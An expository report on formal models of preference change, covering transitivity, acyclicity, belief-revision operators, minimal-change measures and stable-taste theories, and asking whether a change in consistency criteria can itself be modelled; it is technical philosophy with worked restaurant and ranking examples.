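# Preference change when the consistency criteria themselves change

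## What would it mean for the consistency criteria to change?

Preference change, a topic in decision theory and philosophical logic, concerns how an agent's comparisons of alternatives develop over time and how they ought to develop. Most formal work on it assumes a short list of conditions that reasonable preferences must meet, such as transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In these models, when one preference changes, others change as needed to meet the conditions again, while the conditions stay fixed. But people also change their minds about the conditions. A student who reads a good counterexample to transitivity may stop believing that preferences have to satisfy it, and it is not obvious that a model with fixed conditions can represent that change.

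### Preferences and the conditions on them

In decision theory, a preference is an agent's comparison of two alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) follows the usual practice of starting from one relation, "at least as good as", written A ≽ B, and defining two others from it. A is better than B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. A and B are equally good (A ~ B) when both hold. Some properties of these relations seem to be part of what the words mean. For example, nobody can prefer A to B and B to A at the same time. Four further conditions are more contentious, and they are the main examples of what this report calls consistency criteria.

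Preferences are complete if, for any two alternatives, the agent either ranks one above the other or finds them equally good. A person has incomplete preferences if, for example, she cannot say whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be worse than losing the giant panda, but doesn't think the two losses equally bad either. Everyday choices often don't require complete preferences, since a person who knows which of five objects she likes best has no need to rank the other four.

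Transitivity is the condition that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa should prefer tea to cocoa. The standard counterexample is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee in which the first has no sugar and each later cup has one grain more than the cup before it. Nobody can taste a single grain, so a drinker may well find each cup as good as its neighbour. Transitivity then implies that the first and last cups are equally good, but a person who takes coffee without sugar clearly prefers the first.

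Acyclicity is weaker than transitivity. It excludes only chains of strict preference that lead back to where they began, such as those of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she will pay 10 cents for each swap she prefers, a dealer can take her from A to C, then to B, and then back to A, so she ends up with the stamp she started with and 30 cents less. Philosophers call this a money pump. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C but has no view about A and C violates transitivity but not acyclicity.

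Under the last condition, independence, a component common to two gambles should not affect which of them the agent prefers. Anyone who would rather win a trip to Rome than a trip to Oslo should also prefer "Rome on heads, a book on tails" to "Oslo on heads, the same book on tails". In Leonard Savage's theory of decision under uncertainty, this condition is called the sure-thing principle. Many people violate it in a pair of choices devised by Maurice Allais.

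### Three steps

Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, compares the two main families of formal models. The Bayesian family represents an agent by numbers, a probability for each proposition and a desirability for each proposition. The other family adapts the logic of belief revision and represents the agent by sets of comparisons. For all their differences, models in both families proceed in the same way:

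1. Represent the agent's state of mind by some formal structure, and impose constraints on it, such as transitivity.
2. Introduce a local change, usually a single judgement that the agent has acquired from experience.
3. Adjust the structure until it contains the new judgement and meets the constraints again, keeping it as similar as possible to what it was before.

Grüne-Yanoff's own illustration is a diner who prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one, and who therefore also prefers Afghan to Chinese. After sampling the menus she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. She cannot simply add this to what she had, because A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A form a cycle. If she is to end up with a strict ranking of all three, she has these options:

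| New ranking | Comparisons that reverse |
|---|---|
| B ≻ C ≻ A | A with C, A with B |
| C ≻ A ≻ B | A with C, B with C |
| C ≻ B ≻ A | all three |

The preference in step 3 for small changes is called the principle of conservatism. It counts against the bottom row, where the diner gives up everything she used to think about the three restaurants, and it leaves a tie between the other two. Grüne-Yanoff offers three reasons for it. Working out and making a revision takes effort. Old preferences preserve the results of past reasoning, even when the agent has forgotten the reasoning. And long-range plans, along with a person's sense of who she is, depend on preferences that don't change without a reason.

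In this example, transitivity is part of the reason the diner has a problem, and it restricts what can count as a solution, but it is never among the things she might adjust. The table could have included a row in which she keeps A ≻ B and B ≻ C, adds C ≻ A, and gives up the criteria that her preferences now violate, but the three steps do not generate one.

### The model from belief revision

The logic-based family builds on the AGM theory of belief revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, introduces the theory with a database that holds four items: all European swans are white; the bird in the trap is a swan; the bird comes from Sweden; Sweden is part of Europe. Together they entail that the bird is white. If the bird then turns out to be black, the owner of the database has to retract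 at least one of the four items to add this fact and stay consistent, and logic alone doesn't determine which. This is a revision, which adds a new sentence and removes enough old ones to restore consistency. A contraction removes a sentence without adding another. If the owner merely begins to doubt that the bird is white, deleting that conclusion isn't enough, because the four items still entail it, so at least one of them has to be removed too. The guiding idea in both operations is to lose no more information than necessary.

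The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls models like this "input-assimilating". Their central component is a function that takes a set of beliefs and an input and returns a new set of beliefs. The function depends on a fixed account of what follows from what. The theory supplies this account as a consequence operator, which assigns to any set of sentences everything they entail.

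The owner of the swan database can retract any of four beliefs, but cannot retract the rule of inference that leads from them to "the bird is white". Gärdenfors treats the choice of a logic as part of setting up the model, made before any revision. Logic plays the same role for the database as transitivity does for the diner. Every paper in the volume Gärdenfors was introducing assumes classical logic except Cross and Thomason's, which uses a logic with four truth values. Theorists thus choose different logics, but the believer in a model does not change logic during a revision.

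### Two diners

Suppose two diners, Mira and Tomas, both start with the ranking Afghan, Bangladeshi, Chinese. Mira comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan food and adjusts her other comparisons to fit. This is a content change, because her comparisons change but the criteria she holds them to stay the same. Tomas makes a criteria change when he reads about the thousand cups of coffee and concludes that preferences don't have to be transitive. His three comparisons stay the same, and he will book the same table tonight as he would have before.

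None of Tomas's preferences has changed, but the change in his criteria matters when he next loses one. Assume that neither diner thinks it compulsory to have a view on every pair, and suppose that each of them, starting from the original ranking, loses the preference for Afghan over Chinese and is left with no opinion about those two. Mira's criteria say that A ≻ B and B ≻ C commit her to A ≻ C, so she must also give up one of those two preferences. Tomas can keep both because his criteria don't commit him to A ≻ C.

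Suppose instead that Tomas, like Mira, acquires the preference for Chinese over Afghan. What he has to do next depends on which criteria he has abandoned. If he has abandoned transitivity but still accepts acyclicity, he must break the resulting cycle, which he can do by dropping A ≻ B and having no view about that pair. Mira would have to go further and reverse that preference, because by transitivity B ≻ C and C ≻ A entail B ≻ A. If Tomas has abandoned acyclicity too, he can keep all three preferences and accept the risk posed by the stamp dealer. So a change in criteria can leave every current preference untouched and still alter how later changes spread.

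### Whose criteria?

So far "the criteria" has covered three things that often coincide: the conditions that an agent's preferences in fact satisfy, the conditions that the agent accepts as binding, and the conditions that a modeller imposes on any state the model can represent. Saying that the criteria changed is a different claim in each case.

The gap between satisfied and accepted criteria has a close parallel in the theory of belief. Isaac Levi argued that the logically closed sets in models of belief revision contain what a person is committed to believing, which is far more than anyone actually believes. People's preferences can likewise fall short of the criteria they accept. For example, a shopper is choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball and box 2 to box 3 for its green one, and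 assumes without looking that she prefers box 1 to box 3. When she puts boxes 3 and 1 side by side, she finds the red and green balls equally attractive and the blue one in box 3 nicer, so she comes to prefer box 3. Her preferences used to be transitive and are now cyclic, but only the satisfied criteria have changed. She may still believe that preferences ought to be transitive, and either not have noticed the cycle or be annoyed with herself about it. An economist who models shoppers with transitive rankings hasn't changed the model either.

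In Tomas's case, only the criteria he accepts change. His three comparisons remain transitive, and the economist's model fits them just as well as before. No one could tell from his restaurant choices up to that evening that he had changed his mind, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer an agent's criteria from its behaviour.

There is an argument that Tomas has made a mistake. Donald Davidson held that transitivity is part of what "prefer" means, as it is part of what "longer than" means, so someone whose comparisons violate it has undermined the claim to be preferring anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences presents this view alongside versions of decision theory that do without transitivity, and notes that cycles in actual people's preferences don't settle what holds for an ideally rational agent. The dispute can stay open here, because Davidson's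 argument concerns which criteria a set of preferences can fail to satisfy, not which criteria an agent can stop accepting. Even if he is right, people can be wrong about what a word commits them to, so Tomas can reject transitivity as sincerely as someone can reject a theorem.

The imposed criteria can change while the agents stay the same. Grüne-Yanoff describes two agents who both prefer A to B and B to C. One also prefers A to C, and the other has no preference between A and C. A model that imposes transitivity cannot represent the second agent. A ≻ C is missing from her comparisons, so it is false of her in the model, but it also follows by transitivity from the preferences she does have. Grüne-Yanoff's remedy is to replace transitivity with acyclicity, which implies only that she does not prefer C to A.

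The swap matters if, for example, both agents come to prefer C to B and then B to A. The agent with no view on A and C ends with C ≻ B and B ≻ A, and has no choice to make under conservatism. The agent who held A ≻ C faces a tie between two equally small repairs, B ≻ A ≻ C and C ≻ B ≻ A. Imposing transitivity would have hidden this difference between them. However, the theorist changed her mind about how to describe the agents, while neither agent changed her mind about transitivity.

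Theorists have also relaxed completeness. Richard Bradley, who developed the Bayesian model that Grüne-Yanoff discusses, came to regard it as one of the least attractive assumptions in decision theory. According to van Ditmarsch, Hill and Majer (2009), in *Logic of change, change of logic*, he therefore replaced the single pair of probability and desirability functions that represented an agent with a set of such pairs. The agent weakly prefers A to B if every pair gives A at least as high a desirability as B, and she has no settled view where the pairs disagree. This revision changed the model without making any actual person's preferences less complete. As Grüne-Yanoff points out, it still could not represent the agent with the missing comparison. If every desirability function puts A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, then every function also puts A at least as high as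 C. A theorist can't drop transitivity from this model as a separate constraint, because it follows from representing preferences by numbers.

Mira's change fits into step 2 of the three-step scheme, but Tomas's has no obvious place there, because an input is typically a sentence like "C is better than A", and "preferences need not be transitive" doesn't compare restaurants. Perhaps a theorist could expand the representation to include the agent's criteria alongside her preferences, and let an input remove a criterion. Step 3 would then have to restore consistency by some standard: the one the agent has just given up, the one she has just adopted, or a further one she can never revise. Can a criteria change be modelled as one more input, or does it always require a different model?

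## How do input-driven models revise preferences under fixed criteria?

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson published the most developed preference model in the belief-revision family in 1995 and extended it in a 2001 book. Whether this model could treat a change in criteria as another input depends on what it accepts as an input and where the criteria sit in the model.

### Hansson's model

Hansson starts from a set of alternatives and a preference relation R, which is a set of ordered pairs. The pair ⟨A, B⟩ belongs to R if the agent finds A at least as good as B. A relation validates sentences (makes them true) by these rules:

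- A ≽ B holds in R if and only if ⟨A, B⟩ belongs to R.
- "Not α" holds in R if and only if α does not.
- "And", "or" and "if ... then" work as they do in ordinary propositional logic.

The diner who ranks Afghan over Bangladeshi over Chinese has the relation {⟨A, B⟩, ⟨B, C⟩, ⟨A, C⟩}, leaving aside the pairs that compare a restaurant with itself. This relation contains ⟨A, B⟩ but not ⟨B, A⟩, so A ≻ B holds in it.

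Hansson (2001), in *Preference States*, argues that a single relation cannot represent every state of mind. Suppose a juror for a book prize thinks that either the novel or the memoir is better than the biography, but has not settled which. The sentence "the novel is better than the biography or the memoir is better than the biography" should hold of her, but neither half should. A single relation can't represent this, because whenever an "or" sentence holds in a relation, one of its halves does too. Hansson therefore represents a state by a set of relations, and a sentence holds of the agent only if it holds in every relation in the set. For the juror, one relation in the set puts the novel above the biography and another puts the memoir above it. Hansson intends the set to represent preferences that are unsettled, rather than settled preferences that the agent doesn't know she has.

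Completeness becomes ambiguous in this setting. If one relation in the set contains ⟨A, B⟩ and another contains ⟨B, A⟩, then "A ≽ B or B ≽ A" can hold in every relation, and the agent counts A and B as comparable. But neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A need hold in every relation, so she can satisfy completeness as a sentence while violating it as a condition on her actual rankings.

The consistency criteria are a set T of rationality postulates, such as transitivity. The operation Cn_T takes a set of sentences and returns everything that follows from them by propositional logic together with T. A state obeys T if its sentences are consistent and include all their consequences under Cn_T.

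The theorist, rather than the person whose preferences are being modeled, decides what goes into T. Hansson leaves completeness out, and a review of his 2001 book *The Structure of Values and Norms* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains why with the example of a shopper who has tried three of ten brands of ketchup. She buys the best of the three. A fourth brand might be better, but finding out is unlikely to be worth the trouble, so Hansson takes her preferences to be incomplete but good enough to guide her choice. The reviewer replies that one could equally credit her with a complete ranking, part of which she hasn't discovered. Their disagreement is about what T should contain.

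### The four operations

Hansson applies revision and contraction, originally operations on beliefs, to preferences. Hansson's two other operations change the set of alternatives: addition brings a new alternative under consideration, and subtraction removes one. Hansson defines contraction in terms of revision. Alechina, Liu and Logan report in *Efficient minimal preference change* that, for Hansson, giving up α means opening one's state to the possibility that α is false. If the state is a set of relations, adding a relation in which α fails is enough to stop the set from agreeing on α.

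None of the four operations alters T. Each takes a preference sentence or an alternative as input, and both the initial and resulting states obey the same T. If T includes transitivity, an agent cannot use these operations to give it up even one instance at a time. An instance such as "if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C" is a sentence in Hansson's language, but it follows from T alone and so belongs to every permissible state. Contraction therefore cannot remove it, just as it cannot remove "A ≽ B or not A ≽ B". Revising by its negation also fails, because no permissible state contains the negation.

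The order of priorities in these models protects T further. According to Grüne-Yanoff, conservatism ranks strictly below both consistency and the successful adoption of the new preference. An agent must therefore give up a hundred old preferences if keeping them would mean accepting a single failure of transitivity.

### Measuring the smallest change

To pick out the most similar state that obeys T, Hansson needs a measure of similarity. For finite sets of alternatives, one can measure dissimilarity by counting the pairs that belong to one relation but not the other. Grüne-Yanoff applies this to the restaurant case, in which the diner starts with A ≻ B ≻ C and comes to hold C ≻ A:

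| New ranking | Pairs lost | Pairs gained | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| B ≻ C ≻ A | ⟨A, B⟩, ⟨A, C⟩ | ⟨B, A⟩, ⟨C, A⟩ | 4 |
| C ≻ A ≻ B | ⟨A, C⟩, ⟨B, C⟩ | ⟨C, A⟩, ⟨C, B⟩ | 4 |
| C ≻ B ≻ A | ⟨A, B⟩, ⟨A, C⟩, ⟨B, C⟩ | ⟨B, A⟩, ⟨C, A⟩, ⟨C, B⟩ | 6 |

The first two rankings are equally distant from the original, and adding alternatives doesn't break the tie. With a fourth restaurant, D, at the bottom of the original ranking, twelve rankings put C above A, at distances from 4 to 12. The closest are B ≻ C ≻ A ≻ D and C ≻ A ≻ B ≻ D, which are the same two tied rankings with D added at the bottom. B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A moves only one restaurant, but it reverses three comparisons, so its distance is 6. Grüne-Yanoff defends counting comparisons instead of moved restaurants on the grounds that the burden of a revision depends on how many judgements the agent has to change.

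These results assume that the diner must end up with a complete and transitive ranking. Keeping the prior ranking, the input and the measure the same, and changing only T, gives the following:

| Criteria in T | Smallest distance | Closest results |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity and completeness | 4 | B ≻ C ≻ A, or C ≻ A ≻ B |
| Transitivity | 4 | The same two, or C ≻ A with no view about B |
| Acyclicity | 3 | C ≻ A, with either A ≻ B or B ≻ C dropped or weakened to a tie |
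| None of these | 2 | A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A together |

The model can therefore represent both Mira, who accepts transitivity, and Tomas, who has given it up, by using a different T for each, but it has no operation that changes one T into the other.

### What the input has to contain

Hansson has a way of breaking ties, the priority index. This is a list, supplied along with the input, that marks some of the agent's preferences as loosened. Similarity then has two stages. A candidate is better if it changes less outside the list, and only when candidates are equal in that respect does the total amount of change count. (Grüne-Yanoff's text introduces the listed preferences as those to change last, but under the definition they change first.)

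Suppose the diner comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan food because of a wonderful dinner at the Chinese restaurant. It would be natural for this to loosen every comparison that involves C, leaving only A ≻ B protected. Of the three candidate rankings, only C ≻ A ≻ B preserves A ≻ B, so it is the revised ranking. If the cause was instead a dreadful dinner at the Afghan restaurant, the comparisons that involve A are loosened, B ≻ C is protected, and the revised ranking is B ≻ C ≻ A.

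In both stories, the agent acquires the sentence C ≻ A. This is a reason not to treat preference revision as belief revision with different sentences. Alechina and colleagues attribute to Grüne-Yanoff and Hansson the view that preference change does not reduce to belief change and that an account of it must consider priorities. A model can accommodate this by splitting the input in two. The primary input is non-linguistic, such as the dinner itself, and the secondary input is the sentence that the agent comes to accept as a result. The sentence alone determines too little, so the input must also include information about priorities. More generally, we should be more cautious about treating a set of sentences as an agent's whole state when we model preferences than when we model beliefs.

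An index still can't express everything that might be relevant. In Grüne-Yanoff's formulation, conservatism entitles an agent to keep a preference that is consistent with her others until something defeats it, such as a better reason not to hold it. Suppose the Afghan and the Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef and serve rather similar food. Then whatever made the diner prefer C to A may also be a reason to prefer C to B. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that C ≻ B ≻ A, the ranking that the distance measure excluded, now fits best. But C ≻ A ≻ B also puts C above B and is closer to her original ranking, so the similarity between the restaurants seems to break the tie in favour of C ≻ A ≻ B and doesn't clearly justify C ≻ B ≻ A. Grüne-Yanoff is still right about the more general point that an index can't express a conditional requirement such as "if A ≻ B changes, then B ≻ C must change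 too", because it can only sort preferences into those that are loosened and those that are not.

### Ranking the comparisons

The computer scientists Haret and Wallner study the tie directly in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*. Their example has the same structure as the restaurant case. A streaming service ranks an arthouse film above a biopic and the biopic above a comedy, but the user then reports liking the comedy better than the arthouse film.

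Their first kind of operator may return several answers. It takes an old preference statement and a new one, each a conjunction of strict comparisons, and returns a set of statements. Haret and Wallner adapt six postulates from AGM, which amount to the following:

- Every ranking in the result satisfies the new statement.
- If the old and new statements are compatible, the result is their conjunction.
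- A consistent new statement leads to a consistent result.
- Logically equivalent statements lead to equivalent results.
- If some rankings in the result of revising by X also satisfy Y, then revising by "X and Y" gives exactly those rankings. (This combines two of the postulates.)

They then prove a representation theorem, which shows that the operators satisfying the postulates are exactly those that can be constructed in a certain way. For each old statement, one orders all possible rankings from best to worst, with the rankings that satisfy the old statement in first place. The result of revision is then the best rankings compatible with the new statement. Minimising distance is one way to get such an order. Haret and Wallner use the Kendall tau distance, which counts each reversed comparison once, and the three rankings come out at 2, 2 and 3, half of Grüne-Yanoff's figures.

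The tie causes a formal problem. The result contains B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B, which share only the comparison C ≻ A. If the service records the result as the single statement "C ≻ A", it lets C ≻ B ≻ A back in. Haret and Wallner prove that this problem extends beyond Kendall tau to every distance that is symmetric, doesn't depend on the alternatives' names, never disagrees with Kendall tau about which of two rankings is closer, and ignores the stretches that two rankings share at the top and bottom. One measure avoids the problem by treating all rankings other than the original as equally far away, but an agent who used it would throw out her old preferences whenever a new one conflicted with them.

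Hansson's states can represent the tied result because they are sets of relations. A state containing both rankings validates C ≻ A and also "A ≻ B or B ≻ C", without validating either half of the disjunction, much like the juror's view of the novel and the memoir. But the service still has to show the films in some order, and a diner has to choose a restaurant.

Haret and Wallner's second kind of operator returns one complete ranking. To make this possible, they assume that the agent holds some comparisons more firmly than others, an idea they take from the economist Amartya Sen, who suggested resolving conflicts among preferences by means of preferences over those preferences. They need to rank only the adjacent comparisons in the old order, such as A ≻ B and B ≻ C, because transitivity supplies the rest. The procedure is:

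1. Start with the new statement and every old comparison that forms no cycle with it.
2. Go through the adjacent comparisons, beginning with the one the agent holds most firmly.
3. Add each comparison unless it would create a cycle.

For example, an agent might start with the order A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D, holding A ≻ B most firmly, then B ≻ C, then C ≻ D, and receive the input C ≻ A. The procedure starts with C ≻ A and D below everything else. It adds A ≻ B, which implies C ≻ B. It then skips B ≻ C, which would complete a cycle, and C ≻ D already holds. The result is C ≻ A ≻ B ≻ D. If the agent had held B ≻ C more firmly than A ≻ B, the result would have been B ≻ C ≻ A ≻ D.

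A second representation theorem shows that this procedure covers every operator that satisfies four postulates. The most distinctive postulate permits only results that can be built from the new statement and old comparisons. Distance also excludes C ≻ B ≻ A ≻ D, but this postulate excludes it because the agent would have to add C ≻ B and B ≻ A, and she can build neither from those sources.

The proof includes a way to find which comparisons an agent holds more firmly. Having her revise by "B ≻ C and D ≻ A" tests A ≻ B against C ≻ D. Her old preferences form a cycle with the input, so she must give up A ≻ B or C ≻ D. If she ends with D ≻ A ≻ B ≻ C, she held A ≻ B more firmly, and if she ends with B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A, she held C ≻ D more firmly.

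An earlier version of the approach, in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner 2021), lets the agent hold two comparisons equally firmly, and she then gives up both. In the restaurant case this leaves her with C ≻ A and no view about B, the extra result in the table above when completeness is not in T. Haret and Wallner aim to ensure that an agent who makes many revisions makes them coherently, not to determine which revision is right.

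Coherence has a limited meaning here, however, because the theorem in the later paper assigns each old order its own ranking of comparisons, and the ranking an agent uses before a revision need not be related to the one she uses afterwards. Someone who protects A ≻ B today and gives it up at the first opportunity tomorrow can still satisfy all four postulates. She can't violate transitivity, because every result is transitive by definition.

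### How hard is it to change as little as possible?

Finding the smallest change can take effort, even though conservatism is supposed to save it. Alechina and colleagues investigate how much effort it takes, using a simpler language than Hansson's. Their agent has a set of judgements that one alternative is better than another, that two are equally good, or that two are incomparable. The language has no "and", "or" or "if". Nine fixed rules determine which judgements follow from others. They include the transitivity of strict preference and of equality, for example, but not completeness.

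In one example, Alice prefers apples to pears and oranges, pears to oranges, and both pears and oranges to bananas. It follows that she prefers apples to bananas. Then she learns that bananas are much better for her health than apples, and comes to prefer bananas. Before she can add this preference, she has to make sure that "apples are better than bananas" no longer follows from the preferences she keeps. Removing that judgement alone isn't enough, because it still follows through pears and through oranges. She must give up one preference from each chain, which she can do by dropping either her preferences for pears and oranges over bananas or her preferences for apples over pears and oranges.

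Alice has to remove three preferences, because the total is always one more than the number of alternatives between the two in question. Alechina and colleagues prove that this count, together with some standard postulates for contraction, exactly characterises minimal contraction by a single preference. They also give an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the number of alternatives. Revision first removes the preference that conflicts with the new one, then adds the new one and draws the consequences.

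The algorithm breaks ties by always cutting the routes at the same end. This doesn't affect how many judgements are lost in a single contraction, but it can affect how many are lost over two in a row. Suppose the diner with A ≻ B ≻ C first gives up A ≻ C and then A ≻ B. The algorithm removes A ≻ C and B ≻ C in the first step and A ≻ B in the second, which leaves her with no judgements. If she had known from the start that she would have to give up both A ≻ C and A ≻ B, she could have kept B ≻ C.

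Looking ahead might avoid this, but Alechina and colleagues show that minimal contraction by a whole set of preferences is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The problem is NP-hard even if every judgement is that two alternatives are equally good. That case includes the known network problem of separating certain pairs of points by cutting as few links as possible. An efficient algorithm exists for "uncoupled" sets, in which the preferences to be given up fall into groups that don't interfere with one another.

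This weakens one of Grüne-Yanoff's arguments for conservatism. If a revision takes a lot of computation to work out, an agent with limited time may do better to accept a somewhat larger change that is easy to find. The arguments from preserving past reasoning and from the stability of plans are unaffected, because they don't depend on how much computation a revision takes.

Alechina and colleagues leave out the natural rule that if A and B are equally good and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. One reason is that they have no efficient contraction algorithm for a system that contains it. They also think the rule may be too strong. A person can find ice cream and sorbet equally nice as desserts and prefer fruit salad to ice cream for health reasons, without having any opinion on whether sorbet is healthy. Only this second reason is about what preferences should be like. An agent wouldn't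 normally accept or reject a criterion because of what theorists can compute.

### Whether a change happens at all

In all these models, the agent has already accepted the input when the revision begins. Hansson requires the new state to validate the new sentence, and Haret and Wallner assume that the input comes from an authoritative source. But two diners with the same ranking can eat the same dinner, and only one of them may come away preferring Chinese food. A model that takes the new preference as its input can't explain this difference.

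Philosophers have proposed a commitment-based theory of preference change to fill this gap. It gives each of the agent's preferences a degree of commitment, which measures how hard the preference is to dislodge. This is different from how strong the preference is. A tea drinker might like her usual brand only slightly better than the others and still stick to it for forty years. An experience has two components, the preferences that it suggests and an intensity. The theory then has two conditions:

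- If the agent changes, she adopts the ordering that fits the experience at the lowest cost, where the cost is the sum of her commitments to the preferences she would have to abandon.
- She changes if and only if the intensity of the experience is greater than that lowest cost.

Suppose Mira ranks A ≻ B ≻ C, with commitments of 5 to A ≻ B, 2 to B ≻ C and 3 to A ≻ C, and a dinner of intensity 7 suggests C ≻ A. The commitments to the preferences she would reverse total 8 for B ≻ C ≻ A, 5 for C ≻ A ≻ B and 10 for C ≻ B ≻ A. She switches to C ≻ A ≻ B because it has the lowest total and 7 is more than 5. A friend has the same ranking and commitments, except that her commitment to A ≻ C is 6. C ≻ A ≻ B also has the lowest total for her, but she keeps her old ranking because that total is 8, which is more than 7.

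Commitments break the tie, as Hansson's index does, but they belong to the agent and carry over from one occasion to the next, whereas the index comes with each input. The theory makes a demanding assumption about measurement. Saying that a dinner of intensity 7 outweighs commitments that add up to 5 requires a common scale for experiences and commitments, and comparing Mira with her friend requires a scale that works across people. A version with a few ordered levels, such as low, medium and high, assumes less but still requires comparing experiences with commitments. The theory also risks being circular. If the only evidence that a dinner was intense enough is that Mira changed her mind, the second condition explains nothing, so testing the theory would require a separate measure of intensity. One candidate is how pleasant or unpleasant the experience was.

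The theory's consistency criteria are as fixed as Hansson's, and in one respect stricter. In its basic form every ordering is complete, so an agent can reverse a preference or turn it into a tie but can't leave the two alternatives unranked. Among the orderings that already count as rational, the agent looks for the one that departs least from her commitments. She has degrees of commitment only to preferences between alternatives, not to transitivity itself, so no experience, however intense, can make her give up transitivity.

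## Can every preference change be described as an input to a fixed model?

These models may simply have too few inputs. Other theorists have tried to describe far more of what people call a change of mind with a single fixed model. In the boldest attempt, two economists proposed that tastes never really change.

### Stable tastes

A person choosing between two lottery tickets has no preference until she learns that the left-hand one has won. She then prefers that ticket, but she wanted to win all along and only her information has changed. This preference is derived, because it follows from another preference together with a belief. A preference that does not follow from others in this way is fundamental.

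In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed to explain all apparent changes in taste without any change in fundamental preferences, which they took to be constant throughout a person's life and the same for everyone. Addiction and fashion look like counterexamples, so Stigler and Becker offered a model of each.

In Stigler and Becker's model, a heroin addict who seems to acquire a taste for heroin has wanted the same thing all along, a commodity called euphoria, which heroin helps produce. Consuming euphoria today runs down a stock of "euphoria capital", so producing the same amount tomorrow takes more heroin. If he still seeks almost as much euphoria, he takes more and more heroin. On the same account, people who wore large shoulder pads in the 1980s and wouldn't wear them now have always wanted social distinction. Clothes supply it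 only while they are new in the right way, so people keep replacing them.

Stigler and Becker claimed that no other approach had comparable generality and power. But a model that lets tastes change includes the fixed-taste model as a special case, so it is at least as general. The advantage of stable tastes would have to be simplicity, and it isn't obvious that euphoria capital is simpler than a change in taste. Bradley argues in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009) that the assumptions about beliefs needed to keep tastes constant may be just as ad hoc as the taste changes they replace, and no better supported by evidence. The heroin case also gives a physical reason for doubt, because heroin alters the nervous system. If preferences are states of the nervous system, it would be surprising if every fundamental preference survived. This argument won't persuade an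 economist who uses "preference" only as shorthand for a pattern of choices.

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, set out the general recipe. The theorist first divides the alternatives finely enough to credit the agent with a fixed ranking of them. She then treats each original alternative as a gamble over the finer ones, and attributes every change in preference to new information about the odds. Dietrich and List accept that this explains some changes, but they give two formal reasons why it can't explain all of them:

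- An agent who learns by Bayes's rule must already have given some probability to every relevant outcome. She cannot have been unaware of one.
- If all change came from information, agents would never need to protect their plans against their own later preferences. But a man fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him once he is inside.

They add that even where the recipe works, it requires the agent to have beliefs and preferences about a much larger set of outcomes, which is difficult for a human mind. Keeping the tastes simple therefore makes the rest of the model more complicated.

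Information can also change a preference without giving a reason for the change. Suppose a sociable man learns from a letter that a close friend has died, and loses his liking for parties. The letter contained no news about parties, and his liking for them was fundamental. So a preference that changes in response to information isn't necessarily a derived one.

### How fine is the language?

This dispute is partly about how to describe a preference change. *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, by Lang and van der Torre, gives the example of someone who wants to eat the sushi on a plate, learns that the fish is old, and no longer wants to. The example has four states, according to whether she eats and whether the fish is fresh. She likes eating fresh sushi best and eating old sushi least, with the two states in which she doesn't eat tied in between. Learning that the fish is old changes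 which states she finds plausible, but not this ranking. She compares eating with not eating by comparing the most plausible state of each kind, and the most plausible state in which she eats is now the one she ranks last.

Lang and van der Torre point out that whether her preferences over states changed depends on the granularity of the language. If the language has a sentence for "she eats" and another for "the fish is fresh", there are four states and their ranking is constant. If it has only "she eats", there are two states and their ranking reverses. In another example, which they take from the logician Fenrong Liu, Alice is looking for a flat and cares more about price than quality until she wins ten million in a lottery. This is a change in the world if the model includes Alice as part of the world, and a change in her preferences if it leaves her out.

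A theorist can describe the alternatives as finely as she likes. Mira used to rank Afghan food above Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi above Chinese, but after a wonderful dinner at the Chinese restaurant she ranks Chinese first. The theorist can split each alternative in two, such as "Chinese food before that dinner" and "Chinese food after it". Mira's old comparisons then concern only the three "before" alternatives and her new ones only the three "after" alternatives, so one fixed ranking of all six fits both. Some fixed ranking would fit just as well whatever new order she had adopted. Dietrich and List's recipe is more demanding, because it also requires the agent to update her odds by Bayes's rule.

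Refinement can preserve transitivity even for an agent whose choices seem to violate it. Suppose Tomas has given up acyclicity as well, and now chooses Afghan over Bangladeshi, Bangladeshi over Chinese, and Chinese over Afghan. The theorist can describe each restaurant together with the other option available, so that "Afghan when the other option is Bangladeshi" and "Afghan when the other option is Chinese" are different alternatives. Each of the resulting six alternatives appears in only one of his choices, so the choices no longer form a cycle, and some transitive ranking of the six agrees with all of them. Transitivity is still a criterion in this model, but no set of choices between two restaurants could violate it.

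### A fixed weighing of reasons

Dietrich and List call the set of properties that currently motivate an agent her motivational state, M. Her preferences over alternatives can change when M changes, but the weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties, stays the same. She finds x at least as good as y in state M if and only if the weighing relation ranks x's properties in M at least as high as y's properties in M.

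Suppose Ines is choosing a university course, and two properties can matter to her: a great professor teaches the course (G), and the course involves a lot of mathematics (L). Medicine has only G, physics has only L, and biology has neither. Her weighing relation is {G, L} > {G} > {L} > { }, where { } is the combination with no properties. This one relation produces four sets of preferences:

| What motivates her | Preferences over courses |
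|---|---|
| G and L | Medicine ≻ physics ≻ biology |
| G only | Medicine ≻ physics ~ biology |
| L only | Physics ≻ medicine ~ biology |
| Neither | Medicine ~ physics ~ biology |

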